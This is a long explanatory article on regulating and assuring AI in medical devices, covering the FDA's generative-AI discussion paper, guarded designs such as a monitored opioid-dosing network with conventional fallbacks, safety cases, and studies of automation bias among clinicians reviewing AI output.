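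Monitoring works better for common errors with mild consequences, so the FDA could accept more uncertainty for advice about poison ivy than for advice about chest pain. Lenz notes that the FDA offered to let later data fill gaps in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. The agency is already trying something similar in a small pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts companies from premarket approval while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

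### When the supplier changes the model

The maker of the X-ray reader knows when retraining has made its old test results obsolete. The assistant's maker may not know when this happens, because the supplier of the foundation model can change the model. The FDA asks how makers should detect such changes and whether contracts or technical controls could help. A maker could pay for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of its withdrawal. A change control plan approved in advance might cover the move to the next version, but the supplier would decide when the maker had to switch.

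Innolitics proposed in 2024 that makers rerun a test every night. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the assistant's error rate from 2% to 4%, the test needs about 480 questions, by the same formula that gave 86 patients for the fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If the supplier uses the batch fix and a temperature of zero, the maker can more quickly detect a change by comparing each night's replies with earlier ones. Identical questions should then produce identical replies, so one changed word shows that something in the system has changed, even if every reply is still correct. This comparison doesn't work on an ordinary service, because the wording varies from night to night even when the system hasn't changed.

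Device makers also know little about how the supplier built the model. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the supplier would confidentially describe the model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. A device maker could refer to the file with the supplier's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to how a gel capsule maker can disclose its recipe to the FDA without showing it to the drug company that uses the capsules.

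The comparison is limited because nobody can predict a model's reply to a patient from a description of its design. A capsule does one job, and a chemist can work out much of how it will behave from the recipe. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their products are safe and effective. The update commitments may be the most useful part, but large suppliers earn money from many other customers, and the FDA recognises that they have limited incentive to disclose anything.

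### What a medical exam implies

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based", and it was inspired by the licensing of doctors. The agency reasons that examiners sample a doctor's knowledge and reasoning and combine the result with other evidence, rather than testing the doctor on every possible case.

The exam's sample of questions is enough because examiners know that human skills tend to come together, so success on hard questions implies competence on easier ones that weren't asked. Someone who can adjust a drug dose for failing kidneys can almost certainly convert pounds to kilograms, and will notice when a patient's story makes no sense. The exam also follows years of supervised work with patients, and a doctor who is unsure can stop and ask a colleague.

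None of this can be assumed of a model without evidence. Gu's team found that leading models often answered questions about medical images with the image removed, so those answers could not have come from understanding the image. The models in Bean's study named the right condition far more reliably than the right level of care. A high exam score is therefore evidence of how a model will do on similar questions in a similar format, but much weaker evidence of how it will handle a long conversation with a frightened patient. Second opinions are useful when doctors have different blind spots, but if 1,000 clinics use the same model, the second clinic may well repeat the first one's mistake.

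In some respects a model is easier to examine than a doctor. Testers can give it 50,000 cases, repeat each one 29 times, and do it all again after an update. They can directly measure abilities that medical examiners have to infer. Exams therefore suit models, provided that nobody infers untested skills from tested ones. The Chamber of Commerce similarly objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It wants makers to test each task a device is meant to perform and to state where the device is unreliable.

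A licence also makes a doctor answerable, because she can lose it if she harms patients through carelessness. Regulators cannot discipline a model this way. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make the companies that build the tools responsible, as those companies are best placed to evaluate them. That is reasonable for faults that only a developer could find, such as those caused by a changed foundation model. But a hospital should be responsible if it uses the assistant for newborns when the developer tested it on adults.

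### Systems that take actions

An agentic system plans and carries out a series of steps, often using other software, with fewer opportunities for a person to step in. For example, an assistant that renews prescriptions might read the patient's record, ask about side effects, check for drug interactions, calculate the dose and send the order to a pharmacy. If such a task takes 20 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 20 succeed is about 82%. A system that detects and corrects its own mistakes will do better, but if it misreads the patient's weight at the second step and doesn't correct the error, it may do everything else correctly and still order the wrong dose.

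The FDA asks whether such systems need additional evaluation. Its suggested benchmark, stopping for a human before an irreversible step, is easier to turn into a requirement than a benchmark for good conversation. Conventional software can hold every order until a pharmacist approves it, and testers can check that software with ordinary methods. Those checks don't establish whether the pharmacist will notice a wrong dose after approving 200 correct ones.

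A maker can also use a language model without letting it make the decision. Innolitics describes software from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model talks to the patient while a fixed protocol runs behind it. MedTech Dive, however, quotes the US health department as saying that the FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none that is generative. The accounts may differ only in their definition of "generative". In 2024 the FDA reserved the term for devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or function, and it may regard the protocol as the essential part of UpDoc's device.

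Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* names two other products on the way, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, which draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to review. Both received the FDA's breakthrough designation in 2026, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale.

### After the comment period

Comments on the paper closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with a wide variety of advice. The main dispute predates the paper. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that after the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its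 routes to market.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about how much the FDA could do under current law. Lenz thinks the proposals for evaluation before approval fit existing processes and that only those for monitoring may need new powers. According to Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past*, the approach as a whole would almost certainly require changes to the law. Congress may make some of those changes. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, has released a draft PATIENT AI Act that would let the FDA evaluate software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. He is taking comments until 1 December.

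The head of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the goal is formal guidance. Covington warns that this could take months or years, since the agency's main guidance on AI devices came several years after its first discussion paper in 2019. Before that guidance came out, the FDA approved the first change control plans case by case, from as early as 2020, and it may set rules for the first makers of generative devices in the same way.

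## Designing the system around an unreliable component

Tests and monitoring can show how often a learned component errs, but they don't stop an error from reaching a patient. Designers of critical systems therefore adapt mainly by assuming that the component will err and designing the rest of the system so that those errors rarely do harm. The safety requirement then applies to the whole system. For example, the maker of a pump with a dosing model has to show that the pump is very unlikely to deliver a fatal dose, but not that the model never recommends one.

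Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers need a nearly complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that this is infeasible for AI. They would trust AI as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems, some of them conventional components developed to a high standard. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they call this the "safe use of AI" and complain that attention is shifting to "safe AI", the attempt to make the model itself trustworthy. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) gives similar advice, to "box it in and prove it".

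### A model that recommends opioid doses

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump adds a neural network that recommends a new opioid dose every hour for adults recovering from surgery. The network uses the patient's record, pain scores and breathing rate. A nurse confirms each change, but after hundreds of correct recommendations she may not notice a wrong one, so the design shouldn't depend on her to catch errors. The numbers below are invented, and the table shows part of the hazard analysis.

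| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Safeguard outside the network | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network recommends ten times the right dose | Breathing stops | Fixed ceiling on the dose | Doses below the ceiling that are too high for a frail patient |
| The network ignores failing kidneys, which clear the drug slowly | The drug builds up over a day | Comparison with the hospital's dosing formula | Cases in which the formula is wrong too |
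| The breathing sensor slips off | The network raises the dose of a patient who is barely breathing | No increase without a recent reading | A sensor that reports plausible but wrong values |
| The network recommends too little | Severe pain | Alarm if pain scores stay high | Pain in patients who can't report it |
| The network stops responding | The pump keeps an outdated dose | Timer that triggers the fallback | A few minutes at the old dose |

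Conventional code enforces the limits that apply to every patient. The dose can't exceed 0.1 mg/kg/h or rise by more than 0.02 mg/kg/h in an hour. It can't rise at all if the patient is taking fewer than ten breaths a minute or the last reading is more than five minutes old. Testers can check these limits as they checked the pump's original dose limit, because the network's recommendation is only a numeric input to the code.

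The ceiling has to be high enough for the patients who need the most, so it doesn't protect a frail patient for whom 0.05 is dangerous. A runtime monitor, a separate check on the network while it is in use, covers doses below the ceiling. It calculates a dose from age, weight and kidney function, using the hospital's previous formula, and blocks any recommendation more than 50% higher. If the formula gives 0.04, the network can recommend up to 0.06. A smaller margin would catch more errors, but the hospital bought the network to improve on the formula, which it can't do without departing from it. The monitor also rejects patients outside the operational domain and uses a detector for unfamiliar inputs, though the detector misses some.

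When the monitor blocks a recommendation, the pump uses the formula instead, or stops the infusion if the patient is breathing too slowly or the formula's inputs are missing. Stopping an opioid leaves the patient in pain but alive, whereas stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure could kill the patient, so a pump delivering that drug would need a fallback that continues the infusion. In less urgent cases, the system can try to reduce its uncertainty. The National Academies committee gives the example of a car that can't identify an object ahead, so it slows down and moves closer until its camera can. Similarly, the pump could hold the dose steady and request a new blood test.

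The alarm should show the nurse which check failed and what dose the pump is now giving. Many alarms will be false. Suppose the network is wrong in 1% of its recommendations, and the monitor blocks 95% of these errors but also 3% of the correct recommendations. In 10,000 recommendations, it blocks 95 errors and 297 correct doses, so about three out of four alarms are needless. The maker could have the pump switch to the formula without an alarm after a small disagreement, and sound the alarm only if the patient may be in danger.

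### Keeping the guard separate

These safeguards are unreliable if the network can interfere with them. If everything runs on one processor, a fault in the network's software could overwrite the stored ceiling, or use so much processing time that the breathing check runs late. For class C software, IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to identify where parts of the software must be segregated to control risk, and to state how it will ensure the segregation works. The standard's example is to run the parts on different processors that share no resources. In the pump, the network would have its own processor and could send the guard only a number, and only the guard would be connected to the motor.

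Segregation can also reduce the work. Under IEC 62304, each part of a software system has the same class as the whole unless the manufacturer documents why it can be classified separately, including how it is segregated. A part that counts the syringes the ward has used could drop to class A, but the network could not, because a dose below the ceiling can still kill a frail patient.

### When a simple controller takes over

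The pump uses an arrangement called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the system as long as it behaves well. If it doesn't, a simpler controller takes over, one that performs less well but that engineers can verify. The switch has to happen while the simpler controller can still bring the system back to safety.

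Nobody can take a drug back out of a patient, so the pump has to switch early. Suppose a patient who weighs 50 kg is in danger once her body contains 20 mg of the drug. At the ceiling of 0.1 mg/kg/h, the network can add 5 mg an hour. If the monitor checks once an hour, it must take over at

20 − 5 = 15 mg

because by the next check the total could have reached 20. This ignores what her body clears in that hour, which errs on the safe side. If the monitor checks every minute, it can wait until about 19.9 mg, so frequent checks leave the network more freedom. The monitor can only estimate how much drug is in her body, however, and if it assumes healthy kidneys, it will underestimate the amount in a patient whose kidneys are failing. It should assume the slowest clearance that is plausible for her.

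*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes monitors as a kind of certification at run time, since they move part of the assurance work from development into operation. The monitor, the switch and the fallback then become the software that most needs verification. The fallback also needs to run regularly, because a fault in a program that runs twice a year can go unnoticed until a patient depends on it. The pump can avoid this by calculating the formula's dose every hour, whether or not it uses the result.

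### Layers that fail together

Suppose the network errs on 1% of cases and the monitor misses 5% of those errors. The share of cases in which an error gets through is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005

or 0.05%, one case in 2,000. But the 5% may come from a test on familiar patients. Suppose half of the network's errors occur on unfamiliar inputs, such as patients with a rare metabolic disease, and the monitor misses 60% of those. Then the share is

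0.005 × 0.05 + 0.005 × 0.60 = 0.00325

or 0.325%, which is 6.5 times as many errors. Even if the maker improved the monitor until it caught every error on familiar patients, 0.3% would still get through.

The two layers fail together because the same patients are hard for both. Layers can also fail from a shared cause, such as wrong data. Suppose a patient weighs 50 kg, or 110 pounds, and someone enters 110 in the field for kilograms. The network recommends 0.09 mg/kg/h, so the pump delivers 9.9 mg an hour. The ceiling check divides 9.9 by 110, gets 0.09 and allows the dose. The formula uses the same weight, so the monitor detects no problem either. The patient receives 0.198 mg/kg/h, nearly twice the ceiling, although the conventional code did what its requirements specified. A bed with a built-in scale would help more than another check that reads the same record.

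Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, say that the benefit of different designs depends mainly on how strongly their failures correlate. They cite the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) advises engineers not to assume that failures are independent and to base estimates of the correlation on experimental data where possible. It also warns that extra layers can make a system more complex and easier to attack.

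Testers need to show that a system's layers fail independently, because otherwise they are assuming it in place of a huge amount of testing. Suppose a system has three layers, and each passes 300 trials without a failure, which supports a failure rate below 1% for each. If the failures are independent, all three layers fail together less than once in a million cases. Testers would need 3 million cases without a failure to show that directly, by the rule of three, but they have run only 900 trials.

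The maker of the dosing pump can test the layers together. To show that fewer than 0.05% of cases end in an undetected error, it would need to run about 6,000 cases without such an error. If the true rate were 0.325%, testers would see about 20 undetected errors and know that their first calculation was wrong. This works only if unfamiliar patients are as common in the test as on the wards.

### When conventional code can't check the answer

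The dosing formula can check a dose, but there is no similar formula for checking the X-ray reader. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for such a task may have to use AI too, but they want it to differ from the component it guards and to be demonstrably more reliable. The second condition is hard to meet, because a maker that had a network that detected collapsed lungs more reliably would probably use it as the X-ray reader.

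The same difficulty arises with a chat assistant for patients. Bloomfield and Rushby think that training and instructions can't remove all of a language model's harmful outputs, because it has a huge number of defects and each is very rare. They conclude that the system needs external checks, which will probably use more AI. One telecoms practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* wants the guardrails to be produced by a different AI system from the one that produces what they guard, much as a programmer shouldn't be the only tester of her own code. That is sensible, but two models trained on much the same text may still make the same mistakes, so the maker has to measure how often this happens.

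Conventional code can still limit the harm from an answer it can't check. The hospital could set a rule that a radiologist reads every emergency X-ray within two hours, whatever the network finds. A collapsed lung that the network misses then waits two hours at most, and testers can check the rule without interpreting any X-rays. This works because the network only changes the order of the queue. If the hospital let it remove X-rays it classified as normal, a missed collapse might never be found.

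### Hazards without a broken part

Engineers could easily miss the mistyped weight in a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a method developed for hardware. They list every part of a system, how each can fail, how likely each failure is and what it would lead to. The method works well for the pump's motor and sensors because manufacturers can measure how often these parts fail.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that this kind of failure analysis does not suit AI because it assumes random failures, while software faults are systematic. It also examines one part at a time, so it misses failures that arise from how the parts work together. Khlaaf adds that AI models behave non-deterministically. That isn't true of a frozen network like the one in the pump, but the other two objections still apply to it. An engineer could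 list "recommends too high a dose" in the table as a failure of the network, but she could not assign it a single likelihood, because the rate depends on which patients the hospital treats. She would also learn nothing about why the failure happens.

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, developed an alternative called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, and the instructions they give. They ask whether each instruction could be unsafe if it is not given, is given in the wrong circumstances, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or stops too soon. They then look for possible causes of each unsafe instruction.

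The instruction "raise the dose" is unsafe if the previous increase hasn't taken full effect or if the patient has just had another opioid. For example, a nurse might give a patient an opioid tablet at 2 pm and record it at 3 pm, while the network raises the infusion at 2:30 because the patient still reports pain. No part has failed, and the nurse may have followed the ward's rules on record-keeping, but the patient gets too much. A better network wouldn't help, since the tablet isn't in its data. The hospital could require staff to record opioids at the bedside before giving them, or the pump could refuse to raise the dose until a nurse confirms that the patient has had no others.

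STPA doesn't produce failure rates, so it can't show whether 0.325% is acceptable, and it finds only the problems analysts think to ask about. The maker needs both methods, with FMEA for the hardware and STPA for the pump, network, nurses and records as one system.

Khlaaf also warns that a system can do what its makers intended and still be unsafe. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has to get into the correct lane for a turn, but a separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another driver to brake or swerve hard. The pump's purpose is to keep the patient's pain low, and a network that did this perfectly might still give a dose that stopped the patient's breathing, so the limit on breathing rate has to come from the hazard analysis.

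### The safety case for the pump

The maker now has to convince a regulator that the safeguards are enough. It does this with a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines all three. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is an explanation of why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports the claim.

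The pump's top claim might be that a wrong recommendation is acceptably unlikely to give an adult on a surgical ward a dangerous overdose. Three narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| The pump never exceeds the ceiling, whatever the network recommends | Code review, tests, and a wiring diagram showing that only the guard controls the motor | Someone may enter the weight in pounds |
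| The monitor blocks at least 95% of dangerous doses below the ceiling | A trial on recorded patients | All the patients came from one ward |
| The fallback dose is safe for every patient in the operational domain | Ten years of hospital records | Few of those patients were also taking sedatives |

The argument is that an overdose has to get past the ceiling or the monitor, or come from the fallback. Under *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), it would also need a claim that these are the only ways an overdose can happen, with the hazard analysis as evidence. Without that claim, the other three could all be true and the top claim still false. Confidence also falls as claims are added. If the claims are independent and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, she can be only 86% sure that all three are true. With 20 such claims, that falls to 36%.

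Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier's update to the model can make a safety case out of date. Guards reduce this problem. The claim about the ceiling remains valid after an update because it doesn't depend on the network, but the maker has to repeat the trial with the new network to support the claim about the monitor.

### Cases that only look for good news

Leveson objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers who have to argue that their system is safe will collect reasons why it is. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft is an example. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers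 that caused the fire, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the bias is a natural concern. They say external reviewers are a good defence but usually arrive near the end. They want developers to search for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate, and to record each one with its answer. A second team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. Its job is easier than the developers' because one strong defeater is enough to make its case.

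They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. One measure they describe compares how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true with how probable it would be if c were false:

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] ÷ [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

Suppose the claim is that the monitor misses only 5% of errors on unfamiliar patients, and the alternative is that it misses 60%. A trial result's score is the difference between its probabilities under the claim and the alternative, divided by their sum. Catching 60 out of 60 errors on familiar patients is equally probable under both, so it scores zero. Catching five out of five on unfamiliar patients has a probability of 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77 under the claim and 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01 under the alternative, so it scores about 0.97. The five cases are therefore stronger evidence for the claim than the 60, but they don't settle it, because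 a monitor that misses 20% of errors on unfamiliar patients would also catch all five about a third of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on most evidence and think that just asking the question is useful. Their reply partly answers the criticism, but it depends on people wanting to find defeaters. A manufacturer that hopes to sell the pump next spring can fill a document with weak objections and answer them all. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to self-driving cars and lists confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among its limitations. A countercase will be more convincing if its writers don't report to the manager responsible for the launch date.

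### What standards bodies and governments advise

IEC 61508, the general standard for factories and process plants, gives little help with AI. In January 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on the subject, TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions.

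The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. For class II, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference. For class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. The report also grades how a system uses AI:

- **Level A:** the AI is part of a safety-related system in operation.
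- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only to develop such a system.
- **Level C:** the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- **Level D:** segregation and control of its behaviour prevent the AI from affecting the safety function.

At level D the AI itself has no special safety requirements, which gives makers a strong reason to build good guards but also tempts them to claim the level too easily. A dose below the dosing pump's ceiling can still kill a frail patient, so preventing such a dose is a safety function, and it depends partly on how often the network errs. The pump's maker might still claim level D by counting only the ceiling, which the network can't change, as the safety function.

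A technical report gives information and sets no requirements. The successor to this one, TS 22440, is a technical specification in several parts, the first titled "Requirements". According to the British standards body BSI, the scope has not changed. ISO/IEC registered the first part as a new project in May 2024 and closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples, on 11 April 2026.

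In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries published non-binding guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as valves in a waterworks. The agencies advise operators to understand AI's risks, consider whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways for the AI to fail without disrupting critical operations. They also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings.

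A chemical plant can follow this advice fairly easily, because a conventional shutdown system already closes a valve when the pressure gets too high, and the operator can add AI without changing that system. Hospitals have fewer safeguards of this kind. A pump can have a dose ceiling, but no sensor can show that a radiologist has missed a collapsed lung or that a patient at home should call an ambulance. A hospital that kept AI out of every decision affecting safety would have to give up the AI X-ray reader, even if it found collapsed lungs that would otherwise have waited hours for a radiologist.

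## Human review as a safeguard

When conventional code can't check an AI's answer, makers usually have a person do it. A nurse confirms each dose the opioid pump's network recommends, and a radiologist reads and signs the X-ray report an AI drafted. Regulators approve many products on the understanding that somebody will check the output. In a safety case, this reviewer is one more layer of protection, so the maker needs to know what share of the AI's errors the reviewer catches.

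### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. People may act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an error of omission).

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output might have got the case wrong on her own, so her agreement alone doesn't prove bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, describes a stricter measure of bias, which is how often people abandon a correct first judgement for the system's wrong one.

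### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which built trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

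| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists saw suggestions throughout, so the study doesn't show how many of the 12 they would have graded correctly without them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

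AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later study that used a real commercial AI and also measured unaided reading. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with the AI. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers (about ten) alone and 39% (five or six) with the AI. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less with the AI.

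The readers coped better with false alarms. On 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something suspicious, they did better with the AI than without it. Perhaps this is because readers can examine a marked spot and dismiss it, but have nothing to examine when the AI misses a cancer. If so, human review is weakest against the AI X-ray reader's most serious error, failing to flag a collapsed lung.

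These numbers change the sums in a safety case. Suppose an AI misses 5% of cancers. If the maker uses the readers' unaided miss rate of 29%, the share of cancers that both miss is

0.05 × 0.29 ≈ 1.5%

With the 61% miss rate of readers who have seen the AI's output, it is

0.05 × 0.61 ≈ 3.1%

The 29% already reflects how hard these cancers are to see, since the AI missed all of them. The rest of the increase comes from showing readers the AI's output. The study was a small pilot with an unusually high share of AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

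### Doctors using language models

Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

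Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Because the score averages all six cases, scores in the three cases with errors fell by about 28 points if the errors affected only those cases. Using the recommendations was optional, but about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

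Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology doctors answer 16 exam-style questions each. They answered alone first, then saw a language model's answer with citations and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts also make it possible to work out what happened when the model was wrong:

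| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 644 | 92 |
| Doctor right before seeing the model's answer | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

The doctors therefore caught 31 of the model's 92 errors. That catch rate is the product of how often they knew the answer and how often they stuck to it:

(48 ÷ 92) × (31 ÷ 48) ≈ 0.52 × 0.65 ≈ 34%

Without the model's help, the doctors correctly answered 73% of the questions the model got right and 52% of those it got wrong. The same questions tended to be hard for both, as with the pump's network and its monitor.

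The doctors also ended up wrong in 67 decisions where the model was right. The model alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors who reviewed its answers. But the questions came from public collections that may have been in its training data, and a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient.

Doctors who had the right answer were more likely to abandon it when they thought a citation supported the model's wrong one. They kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no citation seemed to support the wrong answer. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

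### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that neither comes from the AI nor shares its source. If someone has entered a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, a nurse who checks the pump's dose against the same record will find nothing wrong. But she can see that the patient doesn't weigh 110 kg, and she can count the patient's breaths. To Chanda's doctors, the citations looked like independent evidence, but the model had selected them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

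Reviewing also takes time. A pharmacist who spends two minutes on each of 200 AI-written prescriptions needs almost seven hours. At 20 seconds each, she needs just over an hour, but she can check only that the drug and dose look normal, without opening the patient's record. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on whether time pressure worsens automation bias. But even an unbiased pharmacist can't catch an error that shows up only in the patient's record if she has no time to read it. A hospital that bought the AI to save time will be reluctant to give her the seven hours.

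The nurse also needs the authority to overrule the AI, and overruling it shouldn't take much more effort than agreeing. If accepting a dose takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a call to a senior doctor, a busy nurse will reject fewer doses.

### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

Reviewers need to encounter errors often enough to stay alert. The experiments above provide little evidence about this, because their AI was wrong in an eighth to a half of cases. A good AI X-ray reader might be wrong once in 1,000. A radiologist who checks 50 of its results a day would encounter an error about once every four working weeks, which gives her little practice in recognising one.

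Even a radiologist whose attention never lapsed would have a reason to defer. Suppose she is wrong on 5% of X-rays, and her errors are independent of the AI's. Each X-ray has only two possible answers, so the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI's error rate is a, the share of disagreements in which the AI is the one at fault is

0.95a ÷ [0.95a + 0.05(1 − a)]

| AI's error rate | Disagreements in 10,000 X-rays | AI wrong | Share |
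|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 68% |
| 1% | 590 | 95 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 509 | 9 or 10 | 2% |

A radiologist who overrules the most accurate of these AIs whenever she disagrees with it corrects nine or ten of its errors and introduces about 500 of her own. If she learns from experience that the AI is nearly always right and stops overruling it, all of its errors get through. If she instead takes a second look at every disputed X-ray, she has to recheck about 50 for each AI error she finds.

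### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

A reviewer who can no longer do the task alone can't catch many errors, and some doctors fear that working with AI erodes their skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres had begun to use it. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist.

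But the fall was measured between two periods, not between randomly assigned groups, so other things may also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could also reduce detection. Doctors who still use AI in other colonoscopies may also search less thoroughly out of habit, without having lost the ability to search well.

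Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm went as follows:

| | Before | With AI | After |
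|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the fall in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. AI didn't help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of those six doctors found polyps less often afterwards, and three found them more often.

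The case for a lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, but the Polish result still matters to a hospital that uses AI most of the time. If the AI is unavailable for a day, doctors may detect less than they did before the hospital bought it.

### Calculators, alarms and heart tracings

Clinicians can also rely too heavily on conventional software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted automated readings of heart tracings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. It cites another study in which wrong alerts from prescribing software led to more prescribing errors overall.

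Conventional software does have an advantage for the reviewer because its errors are more often repeatable and easy to describe. If a dose calculator treats every weight as kilograms, it makes the same mistake each time someone enters pounds. The manual can warn about this in a sentence, and a nurse who has read it knows what to look for.

Conventional software's advantage here is smaller than it seems. A frozen neural network also repeats its errors, and its maker can list groups of patients for whom it does worse. Manuals for conventional software list only the faults already found, so the first users of the Therac-25 could not have learned of its faults from a manual. And a hand-written program that interprets noisy heart tracings makes mistakes that no manual can describe exactly.

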